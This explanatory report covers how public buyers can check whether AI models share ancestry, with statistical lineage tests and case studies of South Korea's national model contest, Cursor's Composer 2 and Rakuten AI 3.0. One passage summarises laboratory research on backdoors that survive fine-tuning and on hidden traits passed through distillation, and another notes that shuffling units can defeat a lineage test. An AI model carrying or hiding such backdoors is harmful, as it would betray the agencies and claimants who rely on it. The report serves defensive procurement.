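# Verifying model lineage and shared ancestry in public sector AI procurement

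## What it means for two AI systems to share ancestry

Two AI systems share ancestry when one derives from the other, or when both derive from a third. Shared ancestry is common because adapting an existing model costs far less than building a new one. It is also hard to detect from outside because models have no reliable label of origin. Governments often can rely only on the vendor's claim that a product is independent, domestic or trained from scratch.

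Suppose a benefits agency buys two systems. One, from a company called Alder, reads disability claims and recommends approval or refusal. The other, from a company called Birch, reads the same claims and flags recommendations that look wrong. The agency pays Birch for a second opinion, but whether it gets one depends partly on the models underlying the two products, which neither company's brochure identifies.

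### How one model comes from another

Both products run on a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a long series of corrections in which the model makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce them.

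Before training starts, the developer sets the network's weights to random numbers. This step, called random initialisation, makes lineage testable. Two models that start from different random numbers may end up equally good, but there is no reason for the four-millionth weight in one to resemble its counterpart in the other.

Pre-training comes next and uses most of the data. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public internet, and the result is a base model. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, by the same report's estimate, so few companies selling claims software will have done it. They can instead start from an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for download. This example uses a hypothetical open-weight model called Cedar, made by a foreign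 company.

Alder fine-tuned Cedar by loading Cedar's weights and continuing to train on old claim files. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the weights in Alder's model are still much like Cedar's. Birch could have built its own product in several ways.

- It could fine-tune Cedar too, on different files. The two products would then be siblings.
- It could merge models, which means combining their weights number by number. If Birch mixes two fine-tuned versions of Cedar in the proportions 60 to 40, each new weight is 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, where *a* and *b* are the matching weights in the parents. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a tool for checking lineage, point out that every mainstream merging method is a weighted sum of this kind or close to one.
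- It could prune Cedar, cutting out layers or units to make a smaller and cheaper model, and then train what remains. Sheared-Llama, one of the test cases in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), began as a pruned Llama 2 and then went through further pre-training. A pruned model can have a different size and shape from its parent and still descend from it.
- It could build most of a model itself and reuse one component. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found this pattern in StripedHyena, a model with its own architecture that took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. "Trained from scratch" is then true of some parts and false of others.

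In distillation, by contrast, Birch starts from its own random weights and is trained on answers that Cedar produced. It inherits none of Cedar's weights but may inherit much of its behaviour. Earlier work had suggested that a teacher model could pass hidden traits to a student through data unrelated to those traits only if both had the same starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that such traits can also pass between models with different starting weights, training data and architecture, so Birch's separate starting weights do not rule out hidden traits from Cedar.

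### Five claims inside the word "independent"

A vendor who calls a product independent may mean that a separate company made it, that its weights were trained from a separate starting point, that its training data differ, that no foreign party controls it, or that it fails on different cases. Some of these claims can easily be true when others are false. The table lists four ways Birch might have built its system and compares each result with Alder's fine-tuned Cedar.

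| What Birch did | Separate companies | Separate weights | Separate training data | No foreign control | Separate failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Cedar, as Alder did | Yes | No | No, apart from the claim files | Disputable | Unlikely |
| Trained its own model on the web text that Cedar's developer used | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Distilled Cedar into a fresh network | Yes | Yes | No, Cedar's answers were the data | Disputable | Unknown |
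| Trained its own model on licensed archives, as a subsidiary of Alder | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Most technical tests address only the claim about weights. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they began from separate random weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition makes independence testable, but it is much narrower than what an official is likely to understand when a vendor says "independent".

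Foreign control is the vaguest of the five. It can refer to who owns the vendor, who runs the servers, who wrote the licence, or who trained the weights. Alder could be a domestic company running Cedar on domestic machines. No claimant's file would then leave the country, but a foreign developer would still have chosen the data and training that shaped how the model reads those files. An agency concerned about foreign control has to specify which of these it means.

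No row in the table has a "yes" under separate failures, because no fact about origin can settle whether two models fail separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) both found that models from different companies often go wrong on the same cases. Overlapping internet text in their training data is one possible reason. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether two models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independent models look like, and on the choice of models and questions to compare.

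### Why a public buyer asks

The agency in the example wanted the second system to check the first, which works only to the extent that their mistakes differ. If each system gets 4 claims in 100 wrong and the mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.04 × 0.04 of the claims, or 16 in every 10,000. If Birch's system errs exactly where Alder's does, both will be wrong on 400 in every 10,000, and the second system will catch none of the first's mistakes. Real pairs will fall somewhere between. Shared ancestry also makes a backup less reliable. If a serious flaw in Cedar forces Alder's product offline, a Birch product built on Cedar will probably have to go offline too.

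Some inherited flaws are deliberate. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it, and fine-tuning does not reliably remove it. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors already present in a model survived extensive further training on clean data. Persistence was weaker in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. More worrying for a buyer, that fine-tuned model scored 91.55% on its ordinary task, against 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so an acceptance test would not have revealed the backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves in laboratory experiments, so the results show that inheritance is possible but give little indication of how often it happens. If someone did find a backdoor in Cedar, its developer could not recall the copies already in circulation,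 and the agency would need to know for itself which of its products contain a copy.

The US Department of Homeland Security recently banned the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The ban extends to contractors and subcontractors and, according to *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026), to any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (EconoTimes, 2026) likewise describes an order, dated 24 July and published on 20 October, that covers products other companies developed using DeepSeek's. The order's wording might even cover a model distilled from DeepSeek's answers. The department's main worry is data reaching servers in China, which would not happen if a vendor ran a downloaded copy on its own machines. But the department also fears flaws in the models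 themselves, which a downloaded copy would still contain. An agency cannot comply with such an order unless it knows which models its products descend from.

Government offices may not know the origins of the models they use. *US government website used AI search tool from China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the website of the Federal Register, which publishes proposed US regulations, had a search tool that ran on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairmen argued that models are harder to trace than equipment because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing the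 source.

Ancestry also matters for licensing and cost. The committee noted that new licences from Chinese developers oblige some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Cedar came with such a licence and Alder did not disclose its use of Cedar, the agency might be depending on software that Alder had no right to sell. Training a model from scratch and fine-tuning someone else's are both legitimate, but training from scratch costs far more, so a ministry that pays for it and receives a fine-tuned model has overpaid even if the product works well. South Korea's contest for a national AI model ran into a public dispute of this kind.

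Ordinary paperwork seldom shows whether two AI systems share ancestry. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency. Public records have gaps too. On Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, naming a base model is optional and nobody verifies the entry. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a survey in which more than 60% of models there documented no parentage.

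### How a test of relatedness works

A tester who suspects that Alder's and Birch's models are related starts by assuming that they are not, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. The tester then measures how similar the two models are and estimates how often unrelated models would be at least that similar. This probability is the p-value. A very small p-value means that the resemblance would be very unlikely if the models had separate origins.

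To get that number the tester needs to know what coincidence looks like, and Zhu and colleagues found a cheap way to simulate it. Within a layer of a neural network, the order of the units is arbitrary. If one shuffles them and moves their connections along with them, the model gives exactly the same answers as before. Now suppose that Alder's and Birch's models started separately. Unit 12 in one then has no special connection with unit 12 in the other, and a shuffled copy of Alder's model should resemble Birch's about as much as the original does. If both models descend from Cedar, their units still line up, and shuffling destroys the match. So the tester makes *T* shuffled copies, counts the number *k* that resemble Birch's model at least as closely as the original does, and computes (leaving ties aside)

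p = (1 + *k*) / (*T* + 1).

If none of the 99 copies does as well as the original, p is 1/100. The method requires some assumptions about how at least one of the models was trained, which ordinary training mostly satisfies, but none about the data.

A p-value of 0.01 means that about one unrelated pair in a hundred would produce a value that low, not that Birch's model is 99% likely to be a descendant. The risk of a false positive (a result that declares unrelated models related) grows when a buyer compares a product with many possible ancestors. The modelDNA database holds 37 base models. If a product unrelated to all of them faced 37 separate tests, each with a cut-off of 0.01, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.99³⁷, or about 31%. Buyers therefore need a much stricter cut-off. They can usually use one if they have the model's weights, because the stronger tests of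 Zhu and colleagues give related pairs p-values too small for a computer to represent in its usual format.

The same researchers also tried their tests on about the hardest kind of unrelated pair to tell from a related one. They trained two OLMo models with the same design and dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Four tests at four stages of training gave sixteen p-values between 0.027 and 0.93. P-values for unrelated pairs should scatter like this, and one in sixteen below 0.05 is about what chance would produce. But an official who saw only the 0.027 and used the 0.05 cut-off common in other sciences would have wrongly concluded that the vendor's models were related.

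Many tools report a similarity score without an exact p-value, so the tester has to learn which scores are normal from control models, which are known to be unrelated. On one score that modelDNA uses, derived pairs score above 0.9 and unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A score of 0.65 between Alder and Birch would therefore be unremarkable, though it might sound damning. The most useful controls resemble the suspect model. Bin Adil and Aamir include OpenLLaMA because it copies the dimensions of Meta's Llama but was trained from scratch.

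Tests also miss real relations. A vendor who fine-tunes Cedar and then shuffles its units defeats the shuffling test above without hurting performance, so a high p-value does not prove independence. Any cut-off trades missed relations against false positives. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, so they designed theirs to return no firm verdict when the estimated probability of descent is between 0.5 and 0.9. That seems right for a tool that publishes findings about strangers. An agency buying a safety check has more reason to worry about a missed relation, which would leave it relying on a second opinion that isn't independent. It could reasonably treat an inconclusive score as grounds to ask Birch for training records, without accusing anyone.

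All of this requires access to the weights, the numbers inside both models. Birch may offer only query access, which lets the agency submit claims and read the model's answers. Outputs are a less reliable guide to descent. When Zhu and colleagues compared how models predict the next word, Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two unrelated models did, although the weight tests easily identified the relation. Distillation, by contrast, leaves nothing in the weights for such a test to find, so any evidence of it has to come from the model's answers.

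## South Korea's contest for a national AI model

South Korea's government launched a competition in June 2025 to build a national AI model, and two of the five teams it chose faced disputes over where their models came from. The head of another AI company accused Upstage, a startup, of fine-tuning a Chinese model and submitting it as its own, but the statistic he cited turned out to be very weak evidence. The other team, Naver Cloud, lost its place over borrowed components, which it had described in its own technical reports.

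### The call and the five teams

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the competition, wanted Korean models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). Teams would receive government-supported chips and data, and a series of evaluations would cut their number to two by the end of 2026.

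The ministry's guidance defined an eligible model as a domestic one whose developer had done everything from design to pre-training, the news site DigitalToday reported. A fine-tuned foreign model would not qualify, however well it performed. In practice, the guidance required weights separate from those of any foreign model. This differed from its aim of reducing dependence on foreign technology, and the difference became important in Naver's case.

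The five teams were led by Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver; the telecoms operator SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI, which grew out of a games company; and Upstage, whose consortium included only startups. They presented their first models on 30 December 2025. Naver had announced two models the day before, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think and the smaller 8B Omni (NAVER, 2025). Upstage entered Solar Open 100B, a language model with about 102 billion weights.

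### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed online that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited a comparison of the two models' LayerNorm weights that found 96.8% similarity in certain sections, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Sionic AI's later account of the same analysis gives the similarity as 0.99.

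LayerNorm, short for layer normalisation, is a small step repeated throughout a language model. Each layer receives a list of numbers representing the text so far. In both of these models, the list has 4,096 entries. LayerNorm rescales the list to keep its values in a workable range, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Each LayerNorm step therefore has 4,096 weights, and a tester can compare them one by one between two models.

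Ko compared them by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how nearly the two arrows point the same way. For lists *a* and *b*,

cos = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²).

The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. Most of a model's weights are scattered around zero, so a cosine of 0.97 between those of two separately trained models would be very surprising. LayerNorm weights differ because developers normally start all of them at exactly 1, not at random numbers, and training leaves them largely positive.

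Four weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose that two of the benefits agency's vendors are Cedar, whose LayerNorm weights are (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1), and Birch, which trained its own model from scratch and has weights of (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1). Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.81 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 1.21 = 4.00. The squares in each list add up to 4.04, so the cosine is 4.00/4.04, or 0.990. The two patterns are unrelated, but the vectors are nearly parallel simply because all eight weights are close to 1.

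Pearson correlation, written *r*, is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average, which removes the common part and leaves only the ups and downs. Both lists average 1.0, so subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) for Cedar and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for Birch. The products are 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which add up to zero, so *r* is 0.

| Compared with Cedar | LayerNorm weights | Cosine | Pearson *r* |
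|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's model, fine-tuned from Cedar | 0.91, 1.10, 0.90, 1.09 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Birch's model, trained separately | 0.90, 0.90, 1.10, 1.10 | 0.990 | 0 |
| A model with Cedar's pattern reversed | 1.10, 0.90, 1.10, 0.90 | 0.980 | −1 |

Even a model whose pattern is the exact opposite of Cedar's scores 0.98. When both lists have average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the two measures are linked by

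cos = (*m*² + *r s*²) / (*m*² + *s*²).

With *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, the cosine is between 0.980 and 1.000 for every possible relationship between the patterns. It still holds some information about descent, but only in differences of at most 0.02.

### The accuser's own reanalysis

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later redid the comparison with both measures and withdrew the original inference. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* also adds controls that were missing from the original accusation. One is INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air. Another is Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently and which has the same list length of 4,096. The cosines below are from the layer where each pair scored highest.

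| Pair | Known relation | Highest cosine | Typical Pearson *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | In dispute | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and descendant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By Ko's original measure, Microsoft's model looked as much like a copy of GLM as Upstage's did. An *r* of 0.01 is also about what chance produces, since *r* for two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers is typically within about 1/√4096, or 0.016, of zero.

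Sionic AI then compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If Solar Open descended from GLM, its tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth layer more than GLM's thirtieth. The average cosine was 0.950 for layers with the same number and 0.940 for all other pairs, and the average *r* was 0.013 and 0.011 respectively. The comparison also showed no sign that Upstage had inserted or removed a layer and shifted the numbering.

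INTELLECT-3 is a useful control only if fine-tuning changed its LayerNorm weights, because unchanged weights would match its parent's perfectly whether or not the measure survives training. More than 90% of these weights changed in the first three layers, though by tiny amounts, and *r* stayed close to 1. In the deepest layers, only about 0.1% changed. INTELLECT-3 is therefore a fairly easy case, and a descendant with much heavier retraining might match its parent less closely.

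A low *r* therefore removes Ko's evidence, but it doesn't prove that Upstage trained from scratch, because shuffling GLM's units would also bring *r* close to zero. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights can neither prove nor rule out that one model descends from another, and recommended stronger tests that use far more of the model. Researchers have tried tests of this kind on Llama 2 and its descendants.

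Upstage also claimed more than the evidence supported. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, correctly said that the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of the model. Each of the model's 48 layers has two LayerNorm steps with 4,096 weights each, for a total of 393,216 out of 102.6 billion. But he also said that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, DigitalToday reported. Ko's comparison had left out those other weights, so it could not show whether they matched or differed.

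### Training records as evidence

Kim's better evidence was the training history. On 2 January, a day after the accusation, he held a public session in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government, and some 2,000 more watched online. He showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. The records included a curve of the model's loss, which started high and fell gradually, while the model's score on a standard knowledge test rose.

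A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so worse predictions produce a higher loss. A network with random weights gives roughly equal probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,608 entries, so its loss should begin near ln(196,608), or about 12.2. A copy of GLM would start far lower, because it could already predict text. A vendor could disguise the copy by giving it a new vocabulary, which would raise the starting loss, but the loss would then probably fall much faster than in a model trained from scratch.

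A dishonest vendor could fabricate training logs, but checkpoints are much harder to fake. An examiner can load an early checkpoint and check whether its loss matches the log, compare it with the suspected ancestor, or briefly resume training from it to see whether the result approaches the next checkpoint. An audience at a presentation can't run these checks. The ministry's ten outside experts did at least read the teams' training logs alongside their technical reports, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

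A government that supplies the chips can also check whether the story is physically plausible. In its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage gives a budget of 480 Nvidia B200 chips and a target of three months for training on 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. About 12 billion of the model's weights are active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, the job takes

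6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations.

Spread over 480 chips and 90 days, that is about 390 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a sixth of a B200's rated maximum. So Upstage had enough computing power to do what it described. If it had only fine-tuned GLM, it would have needed far less, and the usage records should show months of idle chips.

Kim also answered a claim that Solar Open had reused GLM's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. He said the two tokenizers share about 80,000 vocabulary entries, or 41% of Solar Open's, while tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. This is weaker evidence than the checkpoints, since a vendor can replace a tokenizer and keep most of the model's weights.

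Ko had meanwhile moved to a narrower claim, that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code without credit. He had also deleted his first report, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Upstage replied that the large open-weight developers do not publish their training code, so there was nothing to copy. It acknowledged using open-source code from Hugging Face in the software that runs the finished model, and corrected the licence notice to credit the source.

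Solar Open's design resembles that of GLM-4.5. The *Solar Open Technical Report* describes how Upstage compared the model's settings with those of GLM-4.5 and three other model families. Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some specialised parts of the network handle each token. Upstage kept its arrangement of experts close to two published designs, including GLM-4.5's, but departed from GLM elsewhere, for example by using experts in every layer. A developer who copies a design in this way still starts the new model's weights from random numbers.

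Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing "without more rigorously verifying the basis", DigitalToday reported. The science minister praised the episode as a sign that the country's AI industry could correct itself. Correcting the claim within three days depended on Upstage having kept its records and being willing to show them. A company with an equally independent model but no saved checkpoints would have found that independence much harder to demonstrate.

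### Naver's borrowed encoders

The ministry announced its first results on 15 January. It had awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for users' experience. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. Only NC AI would have been eliminated on points alone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). The ministry also eliminated Naver Cloud because it judged that Naver's entry was not independent.

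The objection concerned Naver's encoders, which turn images or sound into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Naver had used an existing open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders, and that Naver had disclosed this in its technical report. In its answers at the briefing, reproduced in translation in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry described the weights as "frozen".

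Naver's published reports only partly agree with this. DigitalToday named the source of the vision encoder as "Qwen 2.4", but *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) names Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that handles images as well as text. The same passage describes the encoder as "unfrozen throughout training", the opposite of the ministry's account. It attributes the encoder's architecture to Qwen2.5-VL but doesn't give the source of the starting weights. The frozen parts are in the smaller model, described in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026).

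| Component | Where it came from | Did Naver train it further? |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, both models | Architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL | Yes |
| Audio encoder, 8B Omni | Pretrained encoder from the Qwen2-Audio work at Alibaba, itself started from OpenAI's Whisper | No |
| Image tokenizer, 8B Omni | TA-Tok, a fine-tuned version of Google's SigLIP 2 | No |

Naver's account of how it trained 8B Omni suggests that the vision encoder did not start from random numbers either. In the first stage of attaching it, the team froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only a small layer connecting them. That would make little sense if the encoder had not already learned to process images.

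The ministry gave two versions of its rule. When a journalist asked whether teams could use external encoders, the ministry answered that this was common practice and that the problem was using the weights "without being updated". A developer might conclude that fine-tuning the encoder would have been enough. But The Korea Times reported that Ryu also said a team using an open model had to reset the weights completely and rebuild them with its own data. A fine-tuned encoder would also fail under that version, and Naver's vision encoder probably would have too. The stricter version fits the original call better, since the call excluded fine-tuned foreign models.

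Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed one made up only a small part of the system. The ministry said this explanation came too late to count and that Naver had never asked about encoders beforehand. The claim about size is plausible. Naver later built a vision encoder with about 637 million weights, which would be 2% of a 32-billion-weight model. Naver had pre-trained the language part itself, on 6 trillion tokens in the first of four stages. Like StripedHyena, which has layers from Mistral, the system was mostly but not entirely independent, and a pass-or-fail rule has no category for partial independence.

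In this decision, the ministry cited what Naver had written about its own models and did not rely on any forensic test. A less candid company might have left that information out, so a rule that relies on disclosure will mostly catch vendors who disclose, unless the buyer also examines weights or training records. Upstage and SK Telecom were criticized for failing to credit their sources properly, but both advanced because the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not grounds for failure.

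Naver accepted the decision and did not apply again. In June 2026 it released HyperCLOVA X CLIP, a 637-million-weight vision encoder that NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes as trained from random initialisation with no external weights. Naver combined it with its own audio encoder in a new 4-billion-weight model, which outscored 8B Omni on every benchmark Naver listed. By June, Naver could evidently do the work the ministry had asked for, but the release is not evidence of what the company had ready in January.

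### Whether training from scratch is the right test

Some Korean academics thought the ministry was testing for the wrong thing. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued that "the rights relationship" is what matters, meaning whether a country can modify a model and run it independently. If it can, he saw no need to insist on training from scratch. Others told DigitalToday that a project aiming for 95% of the world's best performance should allow limited use of foreign parts if the licences permit it. Naver met the licensing condition, since the ministry accepted that the encoders carried no such restrictions.

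Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University sided with the ministry. He said the project was meant to supply AI for core national infrastructure, so its models must not carry a risk of technological dependence. He also thought the government should state its criteria as concretely as possible.

Which side is right depends on what the government fears. If it fears that a foreign company will cut off access, a downloaded encoder with a permissive licence is nearly as safe as one trained in South Korea, because nobody can take the copy back. However, a downloaded copy keeps any backdoor it came with, and an encoder that reads every incoming image would be a good place to put one. No one has reported a backdoor in Qwen's encoders, but a country that wants to rule one out has a reason to care who trained them.

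The ministry's explanation suggests a third aim. It said teams should train models themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience". On that view, the government was paying for Korean engineers to learn how to build every part of a modern AI system, and an imported encoder defeats that purpose even if it is safe and legal. This seems the best defence of the decision, but it is specific to a research competition. An ordinary agency buying claims software has no stake in what its vendor's engineers learn, and would do better to ask directly about control and hidden flaws.

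Even the strict rule covers only the weights in the finished model. Naver selected Korean pre-training documents using a quality scorer that it had fine-tuned from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, another Alibaba model, according to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*. It also adapted its tokenizer from one that OpenAI had published. Upstage trained partly on 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text from pipelines that included other AI models. None of this puts foreign weights into the final model, so a check for random initialisation would not detect it.

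### The second evaluation

After the January results, the ministry promised to refine its standard by scoring teams on how much of the training they had done themselves. A borrowed encoder could then lower a team's score without eliminating the team. The ministry also opened the empty place to new applicants, and Motif Technologies, a startup that had not been selected in 2025, filled it.

The second results came out on 18 August 2026. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the points were again split 40, 35 and 25, and mentions no separate score for independence. The experts may have graded independence within their 35 points, but there is no public confirmation of this. If they did, it probably did little to separate the teams, whose expert scores were all within 2.4 points of one another. Motif was eliminated because the ministry rated its model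 lower on usability, although it ranked tenth in the world on an independent index of AI performance.

Teams continued to borrow designs from abroad. Raschka notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Upstage's second model, Solar Open 2, uses Kimi Delta Attention, a type of layer from the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and that Motif's model draws on the design of DeepSeek V4. The ministry had said in January that it encouraged the use of open source, provided teams did the training themselves.

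A third evaluation is due by the end of 2026. In August the ministry had not decided how to score the three remaining teams, and by late September it was reviewing the direction of the whole project. The science minister said the third round would still go ahead as planned, as Nam reported.

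## Products built on a base model the vendor did not name

Naver lost its place in South Korea's contest because of components it had declared. In March 2026, Cursor, an American maker of coding software, and Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that had received public money for its model, each released a model without naming the base model. Outsiders soon found clues in ordinary text, a label in a server's reply and a few lines in a settings file. Cursor confirmed what they had found. Rakuten reportedly added a copyright notice but does not appear to have explained which model it started from.

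### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor sells an AI coding program. Its launch post for Composer 2, a coding model under its own brand, did not mention any outside model. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer called Fynn then noticed an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's API, the interface other software uses to reach the model. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users pressed Cursor for an explanation, it confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

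An identifier like this is text that the operator's own software writes. Fynn's find was persuasive because a company has little reason to label its model with a competitor's name. But Cursor could easily have changed the label, so a buyer can't conclude anything from the absence of one. Cursor offers its Composer models through its own software, so outsiders had no weights to compare with Kimi's and little other evidence.

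Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, which means Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as Kimi's. That is a fair measure of Cursor's effort, but the final weights still derive from Kimi's. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* summarises the method that Cursor later published. Cursor took Kimi's open weights, continued pre-training on a large body of code, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. If Kimi had a backdoor, even this much training might not remove it.

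*What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* quotes an unusual clause in the Kimi K2.5 licence. It requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5", even if they use a modified version. Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". However, Moonshot said Cursor's use was authorised through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI. A copyright holder can privately agree to different terms, so the missing name does not establish a breach. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models.

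### Rakuten AI 3.0

In December 2025, Rakuten (2025) presented a model with about 700 billion weights, which it described as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Rakuten (2026) released the weights on 17 March under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. Public money covered part of the training cost through GENIAC, a programme of Japan's economy ministry and its industrial technology agency that supports computing for generative AI. In the announcement, Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" along with its own data, engineering and research, but didn't say whose work it had used. The model card, the description published with the files, doesn't name a base model either (Rakuten, 2026).

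The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reported that the configuration file for Rakuten's model gave its type as "deepseek_v3", with 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Those dimensions match DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model. Rakuten's model card lists 671 billion total weights, with 37 billion active for each token, which also matches. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a compressed copy published by the account rakuten-junliu, lists a "DeepSeek-V3 architecture" with 256 experts. The account's name suggests that it belongs to a Rakuten engineer.

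These details establish the model's design but not the source of its weights. Rakuten could have continued training DeepSeek's weights, or it could have copied the design and started from random numbers. The first is much cheaper and seems more likely. Isono and Kumagai (2026) say only that press reports pointed to possible use of a Chinese open-weight model. Their policy brief, *A Non-Hegemonic Framework for AI Cooperation*, published by a Japanese government-affiliated research institute, adds that the lack of transparency drew criticism and that careless use of the term "domestic AI" had damaged trust in the whole industry.

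The timetable does not settle the matter. GENIAC selected Rakuten in July 2025, about five months before the model's debut. If Rakuten had trained from scratch on, say, 10 trillion tokens, the job would have taken

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

At the speed per chip that Upstage planned for, about 440 of the same chips, a large but not implausible cluster, could have finished in 150 days. The ministry helped pay the bill, so it could ask for usage records to check whether Rakuten did anything on that scale. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone with enough storage could also compare them directly, using the methods researchers have tried on Llama 2 and its descendants.

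DeepSeek released a version of V3 under the MIT licence, according to a post in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. The licence allows commercial use and modification, but anyone who passes on a copy or a substantial part must include the original copyright and permission notice. KOCPC reported that Rakuten's first upload left out DeepSeek's licence, and that Rakuten added a file called NOTICE, acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright, only after public criticism. If the first upload contained DeepSeek's weights or code, it broke the licence. The NOTICE file is the strongest sign in the uploaded files that Rakuten used DeepSeek's work, but it could refer to code alone.

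There is less reason to think that Rakuten broke a funding rule. In May 2026 its chief executive submitted *Opinion on Thoroughly Strengthening the Adoption and Use of AI* (Mikitani, 2026) to a government council on digital policy. He asked that public support "continue" to cover domestic AI built on global open-source models, provided that they raised no security problems. The wording implies that such projects already qualified, unlike in South Korea's contest. Mikitani was an interested party and did not mention Rakuten AI 3.0 or DeepSeek, so this is only indirect evidence of the rules. He argued that Japan would fall behind if it insisted on making every component domestically. A government can accept that argument and still require vendors to name the foreign models they build on.

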